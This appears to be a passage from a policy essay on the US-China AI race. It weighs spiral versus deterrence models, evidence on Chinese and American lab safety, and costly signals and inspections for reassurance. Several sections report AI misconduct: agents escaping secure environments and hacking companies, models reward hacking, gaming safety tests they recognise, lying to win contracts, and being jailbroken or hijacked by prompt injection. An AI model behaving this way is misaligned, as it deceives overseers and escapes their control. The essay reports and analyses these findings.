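The argument for haste also assumes that the rival is racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, disputes this in his chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and that some people promoting the story probably believe it while others may be exaggerating.

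If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, an American who uses the example above has set w too low, because a rival that isn't racing is unlikely to win. The United States would then gain little by cutting precautions. His criticism is harder to apply now that leading Chinese companies are openly working toward AGI, though it is still unclear how far Beijing shares their goal. The claim that China is racing could also become true, because Chinese leaders who hear that the United States is racing to dominate them have a reason to start racing themselves.

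Those who favor racing reply that a country well ahead of its rivals can slow down and still stay ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could use part of it to make AI safe. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model partly supports him. With an enmity of 0.8, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the leader's safety from 0.25 to 0.5. But the teams in that model start with their leads, so it doesn't show how much safety a team would give up to gain one.

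Rendall and colleagues criticize Aschenbrenner for assuming that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and that Washington would then make safety a priority. They see little sign that the Trump administration, which has announced that it wants "global AI dominance", prioritizes safety. *The Manhattan Trap* adds that China would have the least reason to attack if it thought it might still win. But if the race were close enough for China to think so, the United States would have almost no lead to use for safety.

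In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States instead focus on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whoever is ahead. Their proposals include making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's military AI. If these measures worked, losing the race would be less frightening, and officials would have less reason to accept a high risk of losing control of AI in order to win.

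The leading state also has to be willing to use its lead to slow down. Graylin estimates that Chinese laboratories are only two or three months behind, so the United States could not pause for long without losing first place. American officials who believe that China is reckless would be especially reluctant to risk that, because their reason for hurrying would still apply once they were ahead.

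## When suspicion of the rival is justified

A government that distrusts its rival may be right. Jervis set out the spiral model in 1976 alongside the deterrence model, and he did not claim that either one fit every conflict. In the deterrence model, an aggressor probes for weakness. If a defender gives way on a small issue, the aggressor expects it to give way on a large one, so the defender has to stand firm even when little is at stake. A frightened rival would see that firmness as hostility.

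Threats therefore make things worse if the rival is a security-seeking state, and concessions make things worse if it is a greedy one. A government usually has to choose without knowing which it faces. Suppose firmness toward a frightened rival would do 4 units of harm by starting a spiral, and concessions to a greedy rival would do 10. If p is the probability that the rival is greedy, firmness does less harm on average when

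10p > 4(1 − p), so p > 0.29

A government that thinks its rival is probably just afraid could still do better to stand firm, but only if a spiral would do less harm than giving way to an aggressive rival. A spiral might do just as much harm if it led both countries to skip safety tests on AI that could escape their control. Firmness would then be better only if the rival was more likely to be aggressive than afraid.

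### 1914 and 1938

Scholars usually illustrate the spiral model with the First World War and the deterrence model with the Second. In the standard account of 1914, Germany feared that Russia's growing army would soon be unbeatable, and Russia feared what would follow if it abandoned Serbia. Each power's mobilization frightened others into mobilizing too, so more threats would only have added to the fear.

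Historians have argued about this account since 1961, when Fritz Fischer claimed that German leaders had knowingly risked a general war to dominate Europe. His evidence included a September 1914 memorandum of German war aims, which included reducing Belgium to a vassal state. Critics replied that a list written after the fighting began doesn't show why it began. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) again spread the responsibility among several governments. If Fischer was right, 1914 fits the deterrence model, and Britain's mistake was to leave Germany unsure until very late whether Britain would fight.

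There is much less doubt about 1938. Britain and France let Hitler take the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, after he called it his last territorial demand in Europe. German troops occupied Prague the following March. The case shows how badly concessions can fail against a greedy state. It is weaker evidence that threats would have worked, since Hitler seems to have been ready for war over Czechoslovakia.

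An American who cites 1938 in an argument about China assumes that China is greedy, which is the point in dispute. Historians still disagree about Germany's motives in 1914 even though the archives are open, and officials judging a current rival have much less evidence.

### Whether a state can know its rival's motives

Offensive realists think officials should not even try to determine a rival's intentions. John Mearsheimer argues in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that intentions exist only in leaders' minds, where nobody can verify them, and that they can change overnight. Because no authority stands above states to protect them, he says, a prudent great power assumes the worst and gathers as much power as it can. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* describes the reply of defensive realists, who hold that a state can reveal its motives by changing its military posture.

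Mearsheimer's point that intentions can change applies well to AI. Even an American official who was certain that Xi Jinping wanted only security wouldn't know what Xi's successor would do with a large lead in AI. Chinese officials have the same problem, because the United States can replace its president every four years.

Randall Schweller objected, in a 1996 article subtitled *What Security Dilemma?*, that the theory leaves out aggressors. States that wanted only security, and knew that the others did too, would have no reason to arm. If one of them is an aggressor, the others are arming against a real danger, not a misunderstanding. On this view, a security dilemma requires two states that both seek security, so anyone who applies the term to the United States and China has to show first that both do.

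Charles Glaser defended the theory in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), arguing that two security-seeking states will still arm if each thinks the other might be an aggressor, even if neither is. Uncertainty also counts against Mearsheimer's advice to gather power, because the rival may be frightened rather than greedy, and gathering power would make a frightened rival more dangerous. But *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* cites Glaser's view that competing is sometimes rational even if the rival will arm in response, and that making a rival less secure isn't bad in itself, since it may deter an attack.

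In an earlier article, Glaser pointed out that Jervis's two models overlook an important type of adversary, the state that is both greedy and insecure. Such a state is harder to deal with than one that is only greedy or only insecure.

| The rival | Effect of threats | Effect of concessions |
|---|---|---|
| Wants only security and is afraid | More fear | Less fear |
| Is greedy and feels safe | Restraint | More ambition |
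| Is greedy and afraid | Some restraint, but more fear | Less fear, but perhaps more ambition |

The last row could easily describe a country that wants Taiwan and also fears American power, or one that wants to dominate an industry and also fears losing its lead. The suitable response to such a rival seems to be strength that protects its owner without threatening anyone. In AI, guarding model weights against theft and repairing software flaws come close to that. Chip limits don't, because they work by taking something away from the rival. Glaser's *Fear Factor* (2024) says the standard prescription for a greedy China or Russia would be to strengthen America's military advantages, communicate its resolve and weaken these adversaries economically and politically, but that the solution "is not so simple" for an insecure one.

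### How far the two countries' aims conflict

Both governments have said they want to lead in AI, and some American analysts think the conflict goes much deeper. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that the two countries want incompatible world orders and that AI is a way to gain the power to shape one. In their view, Beijing is interested in AI agreements because China is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down, and because it expects American law to hold American companies to the rules while the Communist Party makes sure nobody enforces them in China. They compare this lack of enforcement to Germany's violations of the Versailles treaty and the Soviet Union's poor compliance with arms control.

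The evidence about China itself is thinner. Dodge and Hochberg say that China takes the benefits of trade agreements and uses state power to block their enforcement, and they cite as an example an article on the decline of America's telecom equipment industry. They contrast China with the United States, whose institutions, they say, rule out cheating. Chinese officials could answer that the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 while inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. A government that was behind would want a slowdown just as much out of fear as out of cynicism, so China's support for rules is poor evidence of its motive.

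Accusations about distillation are more specific. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, and of having access to Nvidia chips that American rules keep from China. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats test results as some support for the distillation charge. Kimi K3 was strong on general benchmarks but weak at cyberattacks, as one might expect if Moonshot had copied mostly ordinary answers about programming and general knowledge. This is not proof, since Moonshot could also have chosen to train less on cyberattacks.

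Dodge and Hochberg say DeepSeek "almost certainly" used Western models' outputs too, but they give no source, and they note that an AI model largely wrote the section containing this claim. Their example of espionage can be traced to Anthropic, which disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty targets and broken into roughly four, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work.

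The espionage harmed American interests, and any copying of models would have too, so Americans have reason to complain. But a frightened state that had fallen behind would spy and copy, just as an aggressive one would. As in the Bayes example of the two observers, acts that both kinds of state would commit are weak evidence of which kind the rival is.

Chinese writers make a similar case against the United States, based on the chip controls that Beijing regards as containment. The controls reached well beyond American companies, and the Cairo Review says the first package "dragged Japan and the Netherlands unwillingly" into the competition. A Chinese analyst looking for proof of American intent could quote Dodge and Hochberg, who recommend denying AI capability to China and its allies "as broadly as possible". But Dodge and Hochberg do not speak for the government, which they find too mild.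 They complain that Trump's AI Action Plan mentions China only twice, and that the 2026 National Defense Strategy says a "decent peace" acceptable to China is possible.

Van Jackson, a former Pentagon strategist, doubts that either China or the United States is purely defensive. In Security in Context's *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington*, he pointed to the Chinese army's efforts to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, and said there was good reason to think the United States might also want to change the existing order. He was writing in 2023 about military policy, not AI. Jackson finds whole states hard to classify, but he easily identifies plainly aggressive and plainly defensive people inside each. Even the defensive ones work in bureaucracies where nobody wants to look weak. He still recommends that officials ask how their own moves feed the other side's fears,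 because a spiral can start a war whether or not the original motives were innocent.

So Schweller's condition may not fully hold for either country. That doesn't mean the deterrence model fits, since both countries could be greedy and afraid at the same time.

### Drexel's case that China is the more reckless side

A rival that wants only security can still be careless. Bill Drexel, then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), has made the best-known argument that China's AI program is more dangerous than America's. In *Promethean Rivalry* (CNAS, 2025), he writes that the two powers affect the risk of an AI catastrophe through diplomatic agreements, international industry forums and their own safety cultures. Of the three, he considers China's "deficient safety culture, despite the government's regulations" probably the greatest danger. He therefore thinks that spreading American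 AI around the world may do more for safety than limited agreements with Beijing.

Drexel and Hannah Kelley had made the case earlier in Foreign Affairs' *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023). They recalled that the worst nuclear disaster of the Cold War involved a power station, Chernobyl, rather than a weapon, and that authoritarian bungling made it worse. Beijing's haste, they argued, had invited disasters before. Because the state suppresses news of accidents, the Chinese public often can't demand that anyone learn from them. On this argument, the chip controls have a second purpose, because limiting China's computing power might also make an AI disaster less likely, as the subtitle of Joe's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI* suggests.

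Safety cultures differ between countries. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had a much higher accident rate than American ones. But it also describes how the American military's V-22 Osprey program, under pressure to meet a schedule, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused a crash that killed 19 people. National habits are also only indirect evidence of how safely a handful of AI companies will act.

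Some direct evidence about those companies comes from *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026), which estimates that the main Chinese developers have only five to ten people each working on alignment and harm reduction. Employees told CMLKevin and Sun that project leaders want senior researchers on capabilities and that people widely regard slowing development as too costly. The two also say that two-thirds of the training tasks Xiaomi published for one model contained leaks that would let an agent cheat. They run a safety community in China and know people in the laboratories, but they were seeking money to fix the problem they described, and their staff numbers are a guess.

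Chinese institutions also look for these dangers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) in 2025 and rated nine of them medium risk, according to ChinAI. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes tests of whether agents copy themselves, escape or go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools. These tests are evidence against any claim that nobody in China is checking, but they don't show that the companies act on the results.

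### What safety tests have found

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the widest gap between DeepSeek's models and American ones in its 2025 evaluation. Testers used public jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. DeepSeek's models gave detailed harmful answers 95 to 100 percent of the time, against 5 to 12 percent for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The American models included gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, so DeepSeek's open weights alone probably don't explain the difference. But CAISI describes its work as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", which gives Chinese readers a reason to want independent confirmation.

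CAISI's later results were less one-sided. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even with a jailbreak, and that no public hijacking attack took control of it. But the model refused none of ten tasks to build working attacks on software, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models.

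CAISI's method favored the American models in one respect. It tested them as the public gets them, with any extra filters their companies run around the model, but it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own computers, without whatever Z.ai adds to its own service. CAISI acknowledged that testing that service might give different results. The method is a fair way to measure what a criminal could do with GLM-5.2, since criminals can also download it and strip out its refusals, but it is a less fair way to measure how careful Z.ai's engineers are.

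*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), then found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. The testers had switched off the American companies' extra filters to measure full ability, so the results don't compare the two countries' safeguards. They do show that the models with weaker protection were also less able to do harm.

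Independent testers find more variety within each country. The security startup Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of the tracker's tests measures reward hacking, or cheating on ordinary tasks, which is closer to loss of control than a jailbreak is. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the rates for most of the models. Another test covers prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese report on the cheating results, includes the prompt injection figures.

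| Gray Swan test | Lowest rates | Highest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on tasks | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8%; Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 4.1% each | Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8%; xAI's Grok 4.7, 50.9% |
| Hijacking by prompt injection | Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3%; Gemini 4 Carbon, 2.5% | Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3%; Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64.7% |

American companies made both the best and the worst models on cheating. Four open-weight models had cheating rates between 16.6 and 44.1 percent, worse than OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models but better than the two worst. On prompt injection, open models did much worse than closed ones, and the easiest model to hijack was American. Comparing the average Chinese model with the average American one therefore partly means comparing open models with closed ones. The margins of error are also wide, with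 a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5's cheating rate.

Chinese models also differ from one another. The independent laboratory Neo Research tried a three-year-old jailbreak on several of them, and it worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but failed on Qwen3.6-Max and Kimi K2.6, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that the same research found that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never noticing that they were being tested to noticing nearly as often as American ones. A good score is weaker evidence of safety, for either country's models, if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

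### Known accidents

If public accidents were the only evidence, the United States would look like the careless side. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how, by August 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. Reuters looked for Chinese equivalents that September, examining more than 200 documents and interviewing a dozen people. Its report, carried by AsiaOne as *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026), found no evidence that an agent running on a Chinese model had escaped to the wider internet on its own or evaded a shutdown.

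They did find at least 20 studies in which such agents behaved in ways that could lead there. In one experiment, to win a simulated business contract, agents running on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot made false claims about their abilities, and made more such claims when told to try again. Most of these cases occurred in controlled experiments, many of them designed to expose failures. Chinese programmers or AI companies had developed or operated many, but not all, of the agents.

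There are three plausible reasons for the lack of reported Chinese escapes. Chinese developers may contain their agents better, but no public evidence supports this, and the staffing estimates count against it. Their models may not yet be capable enough. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, suggested this, and a Chinese regulator told a foreign diplomat in July that Kimi K3 was three to six months behind the leading American models. Or escapes may have happened and gone unreported. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that nobody outside knows, and Chinese companies have faced less public scrutiny and fewer whistleblowers. American companies look worse by comparison because of their disclosures, but agents did break into those systems, and the companies had failed to stop them.

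The evidence therefore partly supports Drexel's claim. Chinese models have on average been easier to misuse, and their developers probably have fewer people working on alignment. But most of Drexel's reasoning about accidents concerns loss of control, where the known failures are American and the evidence doesn't show which side would have the better record with equally capable systems. Americans have reasons to think Chinese laboratories are somewhat less careful, but nobody has measured a difference nearly large enough to justify rushing as the safer course.

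### Signs that would separate the two models

Much of what officials cite as proof of a rival's motives would happen under either model. Greedy and frightened states both build up their AI, spy, copy a leader's technology and call for rules that would slow the leader down. Other evidence would better distinguish the two.

| What to watch | Favors the deterrence model | Favors the spiral model |
|---|---|---|
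| The rival's response when the other side eases a restriction | It keeps its own restrictions and demands more | It eases something of its own, perhaps after a delay |
| Its conduct once it has a clear lead | It uses the lead to extract concessions | It slows down, or uses the lead for testing |
| Its conduct after losing a reason to be afraid | It builds as fast as before | It cuts back the programs it had justified by that fear |
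| Where it spends most | Tools for coercing others | Protecting its own networks and model weights |
| What leaders tell their own officials in private | They discuss what they could gain | They discuss what the rival might do to them |

None of these signs is decisive. Companies may keep building for profit after their government has stopped being afraid, and a greedy state could ease a restriction as a trick. A state that is both greedy and afraid would show signs of both. The test also has to apply to both countries, since the United States has had the lead for years and how it has used that lead is the best evidence Beijing has of American intentions.

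Judging whether Chinese laboratories are careful requires separate evidence. If the regulator's estimate was right, they would match the leading American models of July 2026 between October and the following January, or later if the comparison is with models that American companies hadn't released. Agents that escape onto the open internet can damage foreign companies, which have no reason to keep quiet about it. A long run of equally capable Chinese models with no reports of such damage would suggest that Chinese containment was working. Drexel's argument would gain support if foreign victims reported damage before the developer disclosed it.

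## How a state can show a rival that its safety measures are real

A careful state can't expect its rival to wait years for a clean record before believing that its laboratories are safe. It can ask the rival's officials to consider its point of view, or it can give them evidence they would find hard to dismiss. Better relations alone won't show the rival whether the safety measures work, and many kinds of contact between governments only let each side report that its measures have failed.

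### Seeing things from the rival's side

Jervis blamed spirals partly on failures of empathy, so an obvious remedy is to ask people to imagine how their own side looks to the other. Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested this in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024). In 2016 they ran matching survey experiments on the American and Chinese publics, using one conflict set in the South China Sea and another in Hawaii. People in both countries thought their own side was acting defensively and the other side offensively. Chinese respondents viewed American intentions much more negatively than Americans viewed Chinese intentions.

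*Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, describes the effect of having some American and Chinese respondents consider how the other side saw things before giving their own views. When the other side de-escalated, Americans who had done this were more willing to de-escalate in return, but Chinese respondents who had done it were more inclined to escalate, because they took the American move for weakness.

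Kertzer and his colleagues conclude that imagining the other side's perspective can backfire when people see a threat to their country's identity or goals. That makes sense because respondents learned nothing new about the other country, so someone who already believed that Washington wanted to keep China down would have imagined an American who wanted that.

Americans might now react the same way. The share who called China an enemy reached 42 percent in 2024, eight years after the experiment. Opinion has improved a little since then, but 71 percent still viewed China unfavorably in 2026. Officials may also differ from the public, though probably by less than people assume. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens and found that political scientists had exaggerated the gap.

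Other reminders have not worked much better. For *How Intractable Is the Security Dilemma?* (2025), Mark Bell and Quek surveyed people in both countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about trade between the two countries, nuclear weapons, how easily one can tell defensive arms from offensive ones, or how each side frightens the other. None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat, according to the summary on HKU's *Faculty members* page.

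People who try to understand someone else's fear may also get it wrong. *Effort versus accuracy* (Landau-Wells, 2024) divided 839 Americans into two groups. One group rated nine ways climate change or illegal immigration might harm them, including physical injury and financial loss. The other group guessed how people worried about the issue would answer. Guessers who also considered the issue dangerous did better than chance. The other guessers fell within the range of plausible answers less often than random guesses would have, although their wrong guesses were closer to that range than random ones. Thinking first about the worried people's emotions did not make guesses more accurate.

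Nobody in that study was an adversary or had a reason to deceive, so officials trying to understand a rival have a harder task. The result suggests that an official who thinks loss of control is science fiction will guess badly at why a rival's engineers fear it. Officials who share that fear may understand each other fairly well on this subject, even if they agree about little else.

According to Abbe, competition makes it more important to understand the other side but also strengthens the biases that get in the way. In one study, Chinese students who took their partner's perspective sent the partner more money when the setting was cooperative and less when it was competitive. In another, people who took a competitor's perspective became more willing to lie. But in a simulated arms race with Canadian participants, pairs in which both players considered the other's point of view reached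 peaceful outcomes more often. Pairs with more empathy, meaning concern for the other player, reached them less often.

Abbe still considers perspective taking necessary, but wants officials to look for information that could prove their picture wrong. Until 2020, the US Army taught a technique at Fort Leavenworth that could help with this. Students wrote down how we see ourselves, how we see them, how they see us and how they see themselves. An American who applied it to AI safety would soon get stuck on the last one and have to find out how Chinese engineers describe their own testing. The exercise can help officials decide what to look for, but it gives them no evidence about what happens inside a laboratory.

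### What makes a safety measure costly enough to believe

Andrew Kydd, whose model showed that spirals can happen without bias, also argued that states can get out of them. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), he claimed that two security-seeking states can always find a way to reassure each other, however little trust they start with. They do it by cooperating on something fairly small before they risk anything larger.

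Yoder and Haynes (2020) present the argument as a two-round game in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. Each state knows its own motives but not the other's, and it assigns the following values to the outcomes.

| Outcome for a state | If it is security-seeking | If it is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits the other's cooperation | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
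| The other exploits its cooperation | −1 | −1 |

Security-seeking and greedy states lose equally if a partner exploits them, but only a greedy state would rather exploit its partner than cooperate. A greedy state therefore gives up more by cooperating, so there should be some sacrifice that only a security-seeking state will make.

Suppose the first round's payoffs are the ones in the table multiplied by α, so that a low α means low stakes. Let t be the probability, below one half, that the other state is security-seeking. Cooperation in the first round proves good intentions if

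- a greedy state won't fake it, which requires α ≥ 2t
- a security-seeking state will risk it, which requires α ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t)

A greedy state might cooperate over something small in order to cheat its partner later over something large, so the first condition requires stakes high enough that such a state would rather cheat at once. The second condition keeps the stakes low enough that a frightened state can risk being wrong about its partner.

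If t is one third, any α between about 0.67 and 2 satisfies both conditions. If t is only 0.1, α has to lie between 0.2 and 0.25. Some range always exists, and Kydd uses this to answer those who think states can never learn each other's intentions. But the range becomes very narrow when trust is low, which leaves the states that most need reassurance little room for error in choosing a first step.

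A safety measure has to pass a similar test, except that the rival wants to rule out a careless laboratory as well as a greedy government. The measure has to be harder for a careless laboratory to take than for a careful one, not just expensive. A ten-day halt in training costs both about the same, and the careless one might stop anyway because something broke. A laboratory that lets outsiders attack its monitoring system and publish what they find risks little if the monitoring is good and a great deal if it isn't, so doing this would be much better evidence of care than the halt, even though it might cost less.

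Quek distinguishes four kinds of costly signal in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021). The AI examples in the table are only illustrations.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | A possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once, whatever happens later | Deleting a finished model that failed its safety tests |
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A law that fines companies for skipping a promised test |
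| Installment | Over time, in payments it can't cancel | A long contract that pays for outside inspectors |
| Reducible | At once, but it can recover the cost later | A deposit that an outside body returns after clean audits |

In Quek's experiments, all four types of cost made a signal more believable when the cost was high. Reducible costs, which the sender can recover later, could do so even when they were low. They look well suited to AI safety. For example, a company could put down a deposit that it gets back if it passes its audits. A company that expects to pass would expect to recover the deposit, while one that is pretending would expect to lose it.

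The rival also has to notice what the state gave up and draw the right conclusion. In an earlier set of experiments, Quek found that determined players were more likely to spend money to prove it, but their opponents did not give way as the spenders expected. Those experiments were about threats, and reassurance may work differently. Kertzer and three colleagues found that groups initially judge an adversary to be more determined than individuals do, and then change their minds less in response to new information. Committees and advisers usually help leaders assess a rival, so this could weaken any signal.

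States also seldom spend money only to send a signal. Dan Altman and Quek reviewed the examples of sunk-cost signals that scholars commonly cite and found almost no clear cases, apparently because governments prefer to spend on things they can use. AI companies have the same preference, so a rival can always say that a company did its safety work to improve its product.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) identifies two further problems. AI may soon change how strong a state is ("power shift") or what it wants ("type shift"), so proof of its good intentions today is less reassuring. Both problems become worse if powerful AI could give one country a decisive advantage. According to the paper, better information would be enough if rivals were only uncertain about each other, but if a state would later have a reason to break its promise, its options also have to change. A signal can sometimes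 both provide information and change a state's options. For example, mobilizing troops shows that a country is serious and also leaves it better prepared to fight. Similarly, handing control of some AI chips to a neutral body would show restraint and make that restraint harder to abandon.

### Reassurance in the laboratory

In a study published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's argument on 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all of them undergraduates. Each game had two rounds. Players learned whether they had the payoffs of a security-seeking state or a greedy one, and were told the chance that their partner was security-seeking, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The stakes in the first round were between 0.2 and 2 times those in the second, where players could earn up to a dollar. Between rounds, they saw what their partner had done and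 earned 50 cents if they correctly guessed the partner's type.

The signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted. At the lowest stakes, security-seeking players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves, so cooperation revealed little about a player's motives. At the highest stakes, they made nearly 85 percent. Players also trusted a cooperative partner more when cooperating had been riskier. Pairs of security-seeking players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes had been moderate.

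But pairs of security-seeking players cooperated far less often than the model predicted. In 14 of the experiment's 18 combinations of trust and stakes, every such pair should have ended up cooperating. With all levels of trust combined, the highest cooperation rate at any level of stakes was just over 40 percent. Even with high trust, the rate never exceeded 54 percent. With low trust, 60 to 80 percent of these pairs failed to cooperate even after moderate stakes, although neither player had anything to gain from exploiting the other.

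Excessive caution explains part of this. When a security-seeking player would have done better on average by cooperating first, players refused 43.4 percent of the time. In one of those situations, cooperating was worth 91 cents on average and refusing was worth 65. Players who refused also learned less from a partner who cooperated. Their trust rose by 0.189 and they guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 0.254 and 79 percent among players who had cooperated themselves.

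Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that experienced officials might behave more rationally than students. But the students had an easier problem, because they knew the true odds that their partner was peaceful, saw exactly what the partner did and could lose only a little money. An American official has no reliable figure for the chance that Beijing wants only security, and may not know whether a Chinese laboratory has stopped a training run.

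The experiment supports starting with steps of moderate size, but it gives little reason to expect one gesture to convince a rival who starts out distrustful. A joint statement that people should control AI is probably too easy to make to prove anything. Full access to each other's laboratories would be too dangerous to offer first. Relaxing the chip controls would certainly be a sacrifice for Washington, but a greedy rival might take it as weakness, and it would give Beijing evidence about American intentions rather than American safety measures.

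### Sharing safety technology

A state can also share a safety measure with its rival. During the Cold War, the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union on permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses this as a precedent for AI, since a country may be safer if its competitor's dangerous technology is under control.

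Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes the ChinAI newsletter, studied such transfers in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He argues that "robust technical cooperation is crucial to building the trust" scientists need before they transfer tacit knowledge (quoted in Asia Experts Forum, *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*). Tacit knowledge is know-how that people pass on by working together, because they can't fully write it down. A government could mail another a description of a lock, but teaching foreign engineers to build a working one without revealing the design of the weapon it secures takes people who know each other and know what not to reveal.

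Much AI safety work also depends on tacit knowledge. Engineers who monitor agents learn from experience which alarms matter and how a model might get around a restriction. If they published their monitoring software, a company without that experience might still use it badly.

If an American company gave its monitoring software to a Chinese one, the Chinese engineers could run it on their own agents and see what it caught. This would give them direct evidence that the tool works, which an announcement can't. But they still wouldn't know whether the American company used it on every agent, or what its staff did when an alarm went off. The American company wouldn't know whether the Chinese one had installed it. So sharing a tool can make an accident less likely in both countries, but it shows each side only part of what it wants to know.

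RAND is wary of technical help, because advice that makes Chinese AI safer might also make it more capable. It suggests that discussing risk management protocols or incident reporting may be safer. These discussions reveal less that could make a rival's AI more capable, but they also provide less evidence that a state's safety measures are real, because a protocol describes what engineers are supposed to do and an incident report describes what went wrong.

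*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests that verification research and shared protocols may be suitable areas for rivals to cooperate on. American and Soviet scientists set a precedent when they worked together on ways to verify nuclear agreements while their governments were bitter rivals. With joint research, each side would know how a verification method worked and have less reason to suspect a trick when somebody used it, though the research itself wouldn't show that any laboratory is safe.

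Such projects need people who already know each other, and those relationships are easier to lose than to rebuild. In 2016, the United States and China opened a center for nuclear security outside Beijing. Rivalry has since derailed the official work, according to NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. Experts from the two countries still met there in July 2026, as part of unofficial talks that began in 2018. They can exchange ideas and stay in touch, but they have no authority to open a laboratory.

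### Letting outsiders check

An inspector could answer the rival's question more directly than any of these methods. How much an inspection proves depends mainly on how often a careless laboratory would pass it. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 0.5 probability that a laboratory is careful, and a careful laboratory passes 95 percent of the time. If the company chose its own auditor and a careless laboratory would pass 60 percent of the time, then after a pass the probability that the laboratory is careful is

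(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 0.61

If the inspectors were independent and thorough, and a careless laboratory would pass only 10 percent of the time, it is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.90

The rival also has to believe the 10 percent figure. An American audit firm with an excellent record might persuade Congress and still leave Beijing at 0.61, because Chinese officials would wonder whom the firm worked for. A team with members from both countries would be more convincing, but it would face the trade-off between transparency and security that has prevented many arms control agreements.

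A halted training run may be the easiest safety measure to check, because records of electricity and chip use might confirm that a data center was idle without revealing anything about the model. Inspectors would still need to know that the company hadn't moved the work to another building. Checking whether a company monitors its agents would be much harder, because inspectors would have to see the alarms and probably some of the work that set them off.

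An inspection's findings can also go out of date. The 1987 missile treaty could rely on a sensor at a factory gate because a missile stayed the same after it left the factory. AI developers keep changing their models, so inspectors who visit a laboratory in September may learn little about the system it is running in December. They would have to stay, or leave behind a device that kept checking. The United States and China use neither method for AI.

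Testing finished models, as the American and British institutes did with Kimi K3, doesn't solve the problem, because the more advanced models that a developer hasn't released are most likely to get out of control.

### The talks of 2026

The two governments have so far tried measures less ambitious than inspection. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classifies them as confidence-building measures. These are voluntary, nonbinding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so that an accident or misunderstanding is less likely to escalate. Unlike arms control, they don't limit what either side may build.

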